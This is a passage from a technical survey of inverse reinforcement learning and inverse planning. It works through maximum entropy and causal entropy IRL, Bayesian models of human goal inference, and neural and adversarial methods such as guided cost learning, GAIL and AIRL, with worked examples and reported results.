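Each Z is the kind of sum over paths that the backward pass computes. The ratio is high if the drive so far has brought the car closer to that destination, and low if the car has moved away. After 10 percent of a trip, the best version of the model missed the true destination by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes. After 90 percent, the errors were 3.1 and 3.7 km. Between 60 and 80 percent, Predestination was slightly better, so the learned costs helped most at the beginning and end of a trip.

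### Taking credit for luck

Taxi routes suit the first version of the method because a left turn almost always leads where the driver expects. When outcomes are random, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* weights each path y by exp(w·f(y)) multiplied by the probability of every transition on the path. The paper presents this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behavior.

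A gamble shows what happens when it has a large effect. A person can decline and get 0, or accept and either win 3 or lose 5 with equal probability. The expected result of accepting is −1. The three paths have these weights:

| Path | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | e⁰ = 1 | 9.1% |
| Accept and win | ½ · e³ ≈ 10.04 | 90.9% |
| Accept and lose | ½ · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.003 | 0.03% |

The model predicts that the person will accept a bad bet 91 percent of the time and win almost every time. It assigns the winning path a high probability because that path has a high reward, even though the person controls only whether to bet, not how the coin lands.

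This also distorts the inferred reward. Someone who values money as described and makes softmax choices with τ = 1 would accept the gamble about 27 percent of the time. If money is the only feature, the first version predicts an acceptance rate of at least 49 percent, whatever the weight on money. With that weight held at 1, the model would need an additional penalty of 3.3 for gambling to match the 27 percent rate, so it would infer a dislike of gambling that the person doesn't have.

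In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) justified the formula more firmly by showing that, among all path distributions that match the features, it gives the one closest to what the dynamics alone would produce. But this search can still change the probabilities of chance outcomes along with the agent's choices, so the model remains too optimistic about luck. They also found that the published algorithm only approximates the visit counts when outcomes are random, which Ziebart confirmed. Their exact algorithm recovered better rewards in experiments.

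### Causal entropy

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed the optimism by maximizing only the randomness in the person's choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

H(π) = E[ Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

"Causal" means that each action may depend on what has already happened, but not on how later chance events turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022) show in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy of a whole path is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. Maximizing the total therefore favors actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the transition entropy "bonus entropy".

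The derivation again uses multipliers w for the feature constraint. For fixed w, the policy must maximize expected reward plus causal entropy. At the last step, this is the problem Kang solved, a single choice with a bonus for randomness. The optimal policy is a softmax, and the maximum it achieves, log Σₐ exp(w·φ(s,a)), becomes the value of that state. One step earlier, the same calculation applies with the expected value of the next state added to the reward. Repeating this back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equation for random dynamics.

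The two versions differ only in how they value an action's uncertain future (without discounting):

| Version | Value of the future after action a |
|---|---|
| 2008 | log Σ P(s' ∣ s,a) exp V(s') |
| Causal entropy | Σ P(s' ∣ s,a) V(s') |

The first formula never gives a smaller value than the second, and it gives a larger one whenever the possible next states differ in value. In the gamble, the first gives 2.31, almost exactly the prize of 3 minus log 2. Ziebart and colleagues describe this as an agent that ignores chance in exchange for a penalty, the logarithm of the outcome's probability. The second gives −1, which lowers the predicted probability of accepting from 91 to 27 percent. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that if every action has only one possible outcome, the two formulas agree and the models are identical.

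Learning still repeats three steps: a backward pass, now with the soft Bellman equation, a forward pass with the true dynamics, and a step along the difference in feature expectations. Gleave and Toyer prove that this procedure maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations if their transitions occur in the proportions that the dynamics predict. A small dataset can violate this condition. For example, if a person accepts the bet three times and happens to win each time, matching the average winnings treats the luck as part of the person's behavior, whereas fitting only the choices does not.

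Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy policy minimizes worst-case log loss when predicting the demonstrator's actions. Log loss is the average negative log probability assigned to the actions actually taken, and the worst case is taken over all policies that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. The guarantee requires known dynamics and accurate feature expectations.

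Three simulations tested the method. In the first, a helicopter hovered under a noisy controller for five short flights. Maximum margin planning inferred a cost function that led to poor control, while the controller based on causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. In the second, three agents chased or avoided one another on a small grid where moves sometimes failed. Causal entropy consistently predicted their actions better than the 2008 method of handling random outcomes. The agents planned optimally for randomly chosen periods, so this result did not depend on their making softmax choices.

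The third simulation modeled a mechanic who tests and replaces parts until a car starts. The mechanic might care about the customer's bill, the time spent or personal profit. The causal entropy method predicted the next action better than a model based on past frequencies, even when that model had ten times as much data. These results show that the method can handle randomness and hidden faults, but the researchers knew the dynamics exactly, which is rarely true in a real workshop.

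The principle is still in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations in which each member responds to the behavior of the whole group. The principle has also influenced ordinary reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust trace soft Q-learning, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, to the 2008 framework. Soft Q-learning adds an entropy bonus to a known reward so that the learner keeps trying every action.

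### Learning without a model of the dynamics

Both versions need the transition probabilities for the backward pass. Abdeslam Boularias and colleagues (2011) removed this requirement with relative entropy IRL, the first model-free method in this family. They start with a baseline policy π₀ and look for the path distribution closest to the one it produces, among those that match the demonstrator's features. The solution has a familiar form:

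P(y) ∝ Q₀(y) exp(w·f(y)),

where Q₀(y) is the probability of path y under the baseline policy and the true dynamics. Snoswell and colleagues show that, for paths of equal length, a baseline that chooses actions uniformly at random gives the 2008 model. Relative entropy IRL is therefore just as optimistic about luck.

The learner estimates the gradient from sampled paths. It lets a machine act under any known policy π₁ that sometimes takes every action π₀ might take, records the paths, and gives each one the weight

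[ π₀(y) / π₁(y) ] · exp(w·f(y)).

Here π₀(y) and π₁(y) are the products of the two policies' action probabilities along the path. The unknown transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel out of the ratio. The weighted average of the sampled feature totals replaces E[f(y)] in the gradient. When w changes, the learner can reweight the same paths without planning again.

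This works only if some of the sampled paths are reasonably good. Suppose the machine moves at random for 1,000 runs, and one path earns a reward 10 higher than each of the others. With π₁ = π₀, that path's weight is about 22,000 times any other's, so it carries 96 percent of the total weight. The learner then in effect compares the demonstrator with a single random run.

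## From 2009: inverse planning as a model of how people infer goals

The methods so far are tools for economists and engineers, but people solve the same problem every day. Someone who sees a neighbor leave the house, pat a pocket and turn back will guess at once that the neighbor forgot the keys. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that observers make such guesses by assuming that other people plan sensibly, then working backward from the actions to the goal. This turns IRL into a psychological theory that researchers can test against observers' judgments.

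### Inverting a planner

The observer starts with a prior over possible goals. For each goal, a planner computes the lowest-cost way to reach it in an MDP. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step north, south, east or west costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1, with no further costs once the agent reaches the goal. The observer assumes that the agent chooses actions by softmax, where β is again the inverse of the noise scale. Bayes' rule then turns the prior and the observed actions into a posterior over goals. This is Bayesian IRL over a short list of goals instead of a continuous range of rewards, so it needs no sampler.

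In the simplest version, the agent pursues one fixed goal. In a second version, the agent may drop its goal after any step, with probability c, and draw a new one. In a third, the agent may visit a subgoal on the way. The paper compares these with a rule that uses only the agent's last move, which is the second version with c = 1.

Suppose a pedestrian is heading either for a library three blocks north or for a café three blocks north and three blocks east. The pedestrian can walk in four directions, each block has a reward of −1, β = 1, and the two goals are equally likely at first. A block in a wrong direction makes the trip two blocks longer, so its weight is e⁻² ≈ 0.135 times that of a block in a right direction. Only north is right on the way to the library, so the pedestrian walks north with probability 1/(1 + 3 × 0.135), or 71 percent. North and east are equally good on the way to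 the café, so each has a probability of 1/(2 + 2 × 0.135), or 44 percent.

The pedestrian walks one block north. That block lies on a shortest path to both places, but someone going to the café could just as well have gone east, so the probability that the pedestrian is going to the library rises to 0.71/(0.71 + 0.44), or 62 percent. A second block north raises it to 72 percent. Then the pedestrian turns east, which has a probability of 10 percent for someone going to the library and 44 percent for someone going to the café, and the probability of the library falls to 36 percent.

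| Probability of the library | After north | After north again | After east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 62% | 72% | 36% |
| Changing goal, c = 0.25 | 62% | 70% | 29% |
| Last move only | 62% | 62% | 18% |

The fixed-goal version gives all three blocks equal weight, while the changing-goal version gives less weight to the earlier ones because the pedestrian may have changed their mind.

### Aliens in mazes

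Baker and colleagues ran three experiments with animations of "aliens" moving through a small maze. In the first, 16 participants saw a path stop partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 participants saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each version and the average human rating, on trials not used to fit its parameters.

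| Version | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule does almost as well as the best planner in the first experiment, because most paths head fairly directly for one goal. The two differ on mazes where the wall has a gap. If an alien walks around the wall although the gap offers a shortcut to goal B, people rate goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest step fits both equally well. The last-move rule gives them about equal ratings. These trials are better evidence for the theory than the overall correlations, because people's answers depend on a route the alien didn't take.

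No single version of the model matches people's ratings best in all three experiments. Baker and colleagues point out that in each experiment, the version closest to people's ratings also best explains the aliens' paths, so participants may have been working out what kind of goals the aliens had. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

### Wanting a truck that isn't there

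The maze model assumes that the agent knows where everything is. Without that assumption, it is hard to separate the agent's beliefs from its desires. For example, the driver with two routes chose B on eight trips out of ten. If the driver believes that route A takes t minutes, the softmax model with τ = 1 gives h = 13.39 − t, where h is the driver's dislike of a hill, measured in minutes of driving. The same choices therefore imply that h is 3.39 if the driver knows that A takes 10 minutes, but only 0.39 if the driver wrongly believes that it takes 13.

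Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, designed a task in which people infer both what someone wants and what they believe. A student leaves the office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants conclude that the student wanted Mexican food most and had expected to find that truck behind the building, even though it never appears in the scene.

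The model replaces the MDP with a partially observable one (a POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state and acts on a belief, a probability distribution over what the rest might be. For a single action a, the observer computes

P(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, d) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, d, s).

Reading from the right, the observer has a prior over the agent's initial belief b₀, its desires d and the situation s. The situation determines what the agent sees, o, through its line of sight. The agent updates its belief to b₁ by Bayes' rule, then picks an action by softmax, weighing the meal against a small penalty per step.

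In the first experiment, 16 participants rated desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 participants saw only the agent's path and had to infer where three food carts stood. The researchers compared the full model with one in which the agent always knows the truth, one in which walking takes no effort, and a cue-based model that computes ratings as a weighted sum of features such as movement toward a truck.

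| Correlation with people | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Motion cues predicted beliefs as well as the full model did, but they did much worse on desires and cart locations. They also required 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 new ones in the second, while the full model used the same principles in both. Baker and colleagues left five scenarios out of the first analysis because no rational agent would take those paths, so these results don't show how people interpret irrational behavior.

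### Costs and rewards in childhood

The model with free walking fails because observers treat effort as evidence of how much someone wants something. A student who crosses campus for a meal probably wants it badly, while one who takes the nearest meal may not care much. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) call this reasoning the naive utility calculus. Its central assumption is that people expect others to choose whatever gives the highest reward minus cost.

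Children seem to reason this way by the age of five or six. In a 2015 study, the same group found that children could use what they knew about an agent's preferences to infer its abilities, and vice versa. For example, a puppet that prefers the treat on a tall box but takes the one on a low box probably can't climb.

Baker and colleagues also cite simpler evidence from infants. In experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and others, infants of 6 to 12 months expected even simple moving shapes to take an efficient path to a goal, and to change the path when the obstacles changed. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017) showed 10-month-olds an agent that worked harder to reach one target than another. When both were available, the infants looked longer if the agent chose the one it had worked less hard for, which suggests that they hadn't expected that choice. Such experiments show that infants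 can rank an agent's goals by effort, but not that they compute anything like a posterior, and the food-truck study tested only adults.

### Goals behind failed plans

Softmax allows for mistakes in individual actions, but people often fail because they didn't plan far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The agent uses its only key on the first door instead of collecting two more keys, and gets stuck. A human observer can still tell that it wanted the blue gem.

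Their agent has a limited search budget, which varies at random. It runs a noisy version of A* in which states with a lower estimated total cost are exponentially more likely to be explored next. When the budget runs out, the agent carries out the partial plan it has found. It plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or meets something unexpected.

The observer's algorithm, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it extends only the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the step. It therefore never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance, which standard Bayesian IRL must do.

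Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with two forms of Bayesian IRL. One sampled states at random when planning. The other received the trajectories in advance, which would be impossible in real use, so it could focus on the relevant states. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of a trajectory, and the average computing time per step.

| Task | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge |
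|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3 goals) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7.0 s |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Computer intrusion (20 goals) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

Standard Bayesian IRL clearly outperforms SIPS on the taxi task, which has only 125 states. On the gems and intrusion tasks it does no better than chance, because its planner hasn't converged after 250,000 updates. With advance knowledge it beats SIPS on all four tasks at this stage, so the large gaps in the table come mostly from the amount of computation planning requires, not from the softmax assumption. SIPS also had an advantage in the test, because the same planning model, with the same settings, had generated the suboptimal trajectories. On paths that five people produced, SIPS ranked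 the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the gems task and 73 percent in the word task.

The better evidence that people assume limited search when they infer goals is a pilot study, though a very small one, in which eight people judged an agent's goal in ten trajectories. SIPS correlated with their average judgments at 0.89, while Bayesian IRL with advance knowledge correlated at 0.51. In one trajectory, the agent walks back to fetch a key it had passed, and both people and SIPS switch to favoring the blue gem as its goal. Bayesian IRL still favors the yellow gem, because under softmax an agent can easily undo its own steps by accident.

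SIPS also needs a list of possible goals, which real observers rarely have. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes this requirement by using cues to suggest goals and a bounded planner to check them. Someone who sees the block "i" placed on "n" might think of "pink", then reject it if the next moves don't fit.

### Do people invert a planner, or only act as if they did?

A high correlation between the model's predictions and people's ratings can't show that each person uses Bayesian inference, because the ratings in these studies are averages. An average can look Bayesian even if each participant uses a different shortcut. Baker and colleagues make only what the vision scientist David Marr called a computational-level claim, about the problem the mind solves rather than the steps it takes. They suggest, for instance, that people might first infer desires from the whole path and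 then use them to work out the initial belief.

The opposing view is that observers learn from experience which movements go with which goals. The cue-based model in the food-truck study is a weak version of this view. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, introduced a much stronger version called ToMnet, a neural network trained on the behavior of many simulated agents in grid worlds. It learns to predict what a new agent will do from a few examples of its past behavior. ToMnet has no built-in planner or Bayes' rule, but it learned to predict that an agent would head for an object's old location if the agent had not seen the object move, much as in the false-belief tests psychologists give children.

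ToMnet makes predictions of this kind without an explicit planner, but that doesn't show that people do the same, since it learned from far more examples of these particular worlds than any participant saw. Adults handled the mazes and food trucks with only brief instructions, and accounted for walls and gaps they had never seen before. This suggests that they used some general knowledge of planning, although decades of watching other people move around obstacles may also have helped.

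Even if people use a planner to infer goals, it could be either a theory of how others act or their own planning ability applied to someone else's situation. Baker and colleagues say their results fit both accounts. To test between them, they propose measuring how observers themselves move through a maze, then checking whether inverting that behavior predicts how they interpret others.

For an engineer, the answer matters less than the difference between how people interpret actions and how they act. According to the 2017 paper, observers may assume that others are rational even when people plan badly. A model could then predict observers' judgments almost perfectly and still be the wrong choice model for inferring what a demonstrator wants.

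### Building the model automatically

In all these studies, researchers chose by hand which goals and beliefs to include. Language models can now do much of this work. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) translates a verbal description of a situation into a formal planning language, then infers the goal using A* search and a softmax model of choice.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also automate the choice of mental variables:

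1. A language model reads the story and lists the states, actions and statements in order.
2. It proposes a minimal model for the question, such as one with a goal but no beliefs, and considers only the last time step.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable and estimates the probabilities that link them, for instance how likely an action is given a goal and a belief. Bayes' rule combines these into a posterior over the answers.
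4. If the posterior is too uncertain, the program tries adding another mental variable, then an earlier time step, and repeats the inference.

The program scores each model as the negative entropy of its answer, minus a penalty α for each mental variable. Moving from a 50-50 answer to a 90-10 answer lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.33, so an extra variable that achieves this raises the score if α is below about 0.37. Because the score measures confidence rather than accuracy, a model that is 90 percent sure of the wrong answer scores just as well.

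AutoToM's accuracy averaged 80.9 percent across five sets of questions about people's mental states, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, averaged 63.4 percent on its own. Models that the researchers specified by hand averaged 82.7 percent, so automating that step reduced accuracy only slightly. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on a benchmark with very long contexts, where accuracy rose from 44.0 to 75.5 percent, and much smaller on short everyday stories, where it rose from 82.4 to 86.9 percent. Language models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so AutoToM's advantage over a current model working alone may be smaller.

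AutoToM keeps the Bayesian structure of the 2017 model but drops its planner. It instead uses a language model trained on text to estimate how likely someone with a certain goal and belief is to take a certain action. Zhang and colleagues report that these estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar.

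## 2011 to 2018: neural network rewards and adversarial training

Relative entropy IRL could learn without a model of the dynamics, but its reward was still a weighted sum of features chosen by hand, which took detailed knowledge of the task. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) mentions an earlier table tennis project whose features included the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow.

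Even with good features, a weighted sum can't express some simple preferences. Suppose the reward is positive near both a red and a blue object, negative near only a red one, and zero otherwise. Let x be 1 near a red object and y be 1 near a blue one, and let both be 0 elsewhere. The sum w₀ + w₁x + w₂y must be zero away from both objects, so w₀ = 0, and zero near only a blue object, so w₂ = 0. It then gives every place near a red object the same reward, w₁, whether or not a blue one is also nearby. LEARCH could combine the two features itself, but it needed nearly optimal demonstrations.

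### Gaussian process rewards

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, kept the maximum entropy model of choice and replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. A kernel defines how closely the rewards of two states with features x and x' vary together:

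k(x,x') = β exp( −½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)² ).

Here β sets the variance of the rewards and Λᵢ sets the relevance of feature i. If two states differ by 1 on a single feature with Λᵢ = 1, their rewards have a correlation of 0.61 and can easily differ. With Λᵢ = 0.01 the correlation is 0.995, so the feature has little effect on the reward.

The method, GPIRL, learns the rewards u at a limited number of "inducing points", which are the states on the demonstrated paths plus some random ones. It interpolates the reward everywhere else:

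r(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u,

where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the inducing points, and K contains the kernel values among the inducing points themselves. GPIRL then adjusts u, β and Λ together to maximize the log probability of the demonstrated actions plus the log probability of u under the Gaussian process. The second term favors smooth rewards, and a further penalty favors few relevant features.

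Levine and colleagues tested GPIRL on Objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid of colored objects with the kind of reward described above. Moves went in a random direction 30 percent of the time, and each demonstration had eight steps. With 16 or more demonstrations, the learned rewards consistently performed as well as the true one, and they generalized well to new maps. Linear maximum entropy IRL did worse. However, GPIRL scales poorly because it must invert the matrix K at every step of the optimization, which takes about a thousand times as long with ten times as many inducing points.

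### Backpropagating the difference in visits

A neural network avoids this problem because the time it needs to compute a reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum entropy gradient extends to networks by the chain rule:

∂L/∂θ = Σₛ ( μ_E(s) − E[μ(s)] ) · ∂r(s)/∂θ.

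L is the log likelihood, θ contains the network's weights, μ_E(s) is how often the demonstrator visits state s, and E[μ(s)] is the expected number of visits under the model. In each round of training, the network computes a reward for every state from its features. The usual backward and forward passes then give the expected visits, and backpropagation uses the difference between the demonstrator's visits and the expected visits at each state as the error signal. This raises the reward of states that the demonstrator visits more often than expected.

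If the network is a single linear layer, ∂r(s)/∂θ is the features of s, and the sum becomes the difference in feature expectations.

For the driver with two routes, a network that starts by assigning both routes the same reward gets an error signal of +0.3 for route B and −0.3 for route A. Training stops when B's reward exceeds A's by log 4 ≈ 1.39. With the weight on minutes fixed, a linear reward would need h = 3.39 to produce this difference. A network can produce it with many different reward functions, so it doesn't give a single penalty per hill, and its prediction for a road with three hills depends on how it extrapolates.

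Wulfmeier and colleagues found that their method matched GPIRL on Objectworld but needed more demonstrations to do so. They also designed Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3 by 3 neighborhood are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. GPIRL did poorly because its kernel treats neighborhoods that differ in one cell as similar, even though they can have opposite rewards. The network learned to count the blue cells and reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. With convolutional layers, which look at a small patch of the map at a time, the network could also learn from the raw map, though it needed more data. All these tests used small grids with known dynamics, and every update required planning over the whole grid.

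### Guided cost learning

A robot arm has no such grid, and nobody knows the exact dynamics of a plate sliding into a dish rack. Finn and colleagues therefore estimated the normalizing sum Z from sampled paths, as relative entropy IRL does. They worked with a cost c(y), which is minus the total reward of path y, and trained a neural network to minimize

average c(y) over the demonstrations + log [ (1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(yⱼ)) / q(yⱼ) ].

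The second term estimates log Z from M sampled paths, where q(yⱼ) is the probability of drawing path yⱼ. Relative entropy IRL keeps q fixed, so its estimate can depend almost entirely on one lucky path. If q were proportional to exp(−c), every ratio in the sum would equal Z and a single sample would be enough. This q isn't available in advance because c is unknown, so guided cost learning improves both together:

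1. Run the robot with its current controller and record a few paths.
2. Add them to the samples from earlier rounds.
3. Update the cost network, lowering the cost of the demonstrated paths and raising the cost of the sampled ones, especially those that currently look cheap.
4. Improve the controller slightly for the new cost, with a limit on how far it can change, and return to step 1.

These small improvements replace the inner loop and rely on a linear model of the dynamics, which the algorithm fits to the latest paths. Two penalties keep the cost network from overfitting. One discourages abrupt changes in cost along a path, and the other discourages costs that rise as a demonstration approaches its goal.

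Finn and colleagues tested the method by having a PR2, a two-armed research robot, place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup that it had to locate by camera. People first guided the robot's arm through each task 25 to 30 times. With a cost function that the researchers wrote by hand for the plate task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

| Success rate | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning | Learned cost, reused for a new target position |
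|---|---|---|---|
| Placing the plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

A simpler cost function without hidden layers never succeeded at pouring, so the network was necessary. When the cup moved, the robot usually succeeded if it continued to update the cost while practicing, but it usually failed if it optimized the finished cost from scratch (last column), which is a poor result for a method meant to recover a reward. Finn and colleagues concluded that on complex tasks the cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggested keeping the controller and discarding the cost.

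### Imitation without the reward

If the cost is disposable, a learner may not need to compute it at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, worked out which policy results from running IRL and then reinforcement learning on its answer, and looked for a direct way to get there. Write d_π and d_E for the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator, and H(π) for the learner's causal entropy. Leaving out constant factors, maximum causal entropy IRL with a penalty ψ(c) on the cost solves

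max over c, min over π of [ Σ (d_π − d_E)·c − H(π) − ψ(c) ],

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. It looks for a cost under which the demonstrator does better than every other policy. For a convex penalty, this problem has a saddle point, and the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. Taking the maximum over c first leaves

min over π of [ ψ*(d_π − d_E) − H(π) ], where ψ*(x) = max over c of [ Σ x·c − ψ(c) ].

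The problem is now to find a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's, with no cost left in it. The penalty ψ determines what "close" means. With no penalty, any mismatch could receive an unlimited cost, so the learner would have to match every entry exactly. Exact matching is useless with only a few recordings, because the learner could never enter a state missing from them. If ψ allows only costs that are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length at most 1, the result is Abbeel and Ng's distance between feature expectations. If the weights must instead be nonnegative and sum to 1, the result is Syed and Schapire's game.

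Ho and Ermon's own penalty allows any negative cost and charges the average of −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. Substituting this into ψ* cancels the terms d_E·c and leaves

max over c of Σ [ d_π·c + d_E·log(1 − eᶜ) ].

Since c is negative, D = eᶜ lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. The full problem becomes

min over π, max over D of [ E_π log D(s,a) + E_E log(1 − D(s,a)) − λH(π) ],

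where E_π and E_E are averages over the learner's and the demonstrator's state-action pairs and λ sets the weight on entropy. D is now a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. Generative adversarial networks, introduced by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, use the same game to produce realistic images.

For a fixed policy, setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives D = d_π/(d_π + d_E). With m as the average of the two occupancy measures, the first two terms then equal

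KL(d_π ‖ m) + KL(d_E ‖ m) − log 4.

The two KL terms add up to twice the usual Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. When λ is zero, the objective of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is therefore to match the demonstrator's behavior exactly. In practice, GAIL alternates between improving the discriminator slightly and taking a small policy step with log D as the cost.

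### GAIL's scores

Ho and Ermon trained demonstrators to control simulated bodies in the MuJoCo physics engine, then gave each learner a few recordings of about 50 steps each.

| Task (demonstrator's score) | Demonstrations | Behavioral cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (3,571) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 |
| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| HalfCheetah (4,463) | 4 | −494 | 4,516 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 |
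| Walker (6,717) | 4 | 32 | 4,878 |
| | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 |
| Ant (4,228) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (9,575) | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 |

These results are impressive because four demonstrations contain only about 200 state-action pairs. Matching a fixed list of features did much worse on some bodies. On Ant, it scored −2,053 with four demonstrations, while a policy that moves at random scores about −70. But GAIL did worse than behavioral cloning on Reacher, an arm that moves to a target. With four demonstrations, behavioral cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, below the random policy's −43.

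GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment during training, while behavioral cloning needs none. GAIL used 25 million simulated steps for most of these tasks and 75 million for Humanoid, roughly as many as it takes to train the demonstrators from the true reward. A real robot would wear out before completing 75 million steps.

### Why the discriminator isn't a reward

The discriminator guides the learner during training, but it stops being useful as a reward once the learner matches the expert. In the example of the driver with two routes, let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a choice came from the learner. While the learner still takes each route half the time, the best discriminator gives D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71 for route A and 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) = 0.38 for route B. The costs, log D, are −0.34 and −0.96, so B has the lower cost and the learner takes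 it more often. Once the learner takes B 80 percent of the time, as the driver does, D is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69 for both routes. A new learner trained on these costs would have no reason to prefer either route.

### A discriminator with a reward inside

In a second 2016 paper, Finn and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is itself a kind of adversarial training if the discriminator has a particular form. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this form to single steps instead of whole paths:

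D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a | s) ).

Here D is the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator, the reverse of GAIL's convention. The learner's action probability π(a | s) goes directly into the formula, and only f is trained. At the optimum D is again 0.5 everywhere, but this now requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a | s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. For the driver, f is log 0.8 for route B and log 0.2 for route A. The gap is 1.39, so f still encodes the driver's preference even though D can no longer distinguish the demonstrator from the learner. The value of h is 3.39, as in Rust's model with τ = 1.

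With more than one decision, however, f has the same flaw as the reward log π in the machine example. It equals the demonstrator's advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which depends on the original dynamics. To separate the reward from the dynamics, adversarial IRL (AIRL) splits f into two parts:

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

In this formula h is a learned function of the state, not the driver's dislike of hills. The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. If each action has one possible outcome and the true reward depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), which has the same form as f. So g can represent the reward and h the value function. Training otherwise resembles GAIL's. The learner collects paths, the discriminator learns to classify them, and the learner improves its policy using log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π.

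Fu and colleagues proved that g(s) = r(s) + a constant and h(s) = V(s) + a constant under these conditions:

- The dynamics are deterministic.
- The true reward and g both depend only on the state.
- Training reaches the optimal f.
- All states are linked, where two states that can both follow the same state count as linked, and so do states joined by a chain of such links.

The proof sets the two expressions for f equal and rearranges them, so that a function of s equals γ(V(s') − h(s')) for every possible next state s'. V − h must therefore be the same for all states that can follow s, and the links between states extend this to every state. Because h differs from V only by a constant, g differs from the true reward only by a constant.

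The linking condition can fail in an ordinary grid. Suppose the squares are colored like a chessboard and every move goes to an adjacent square. The agent then alternates between black and white, so no black square is linked to a white one, and the learned reward could be too high on every black square relative to the white ones. Letting the agent stay in place would fix this.

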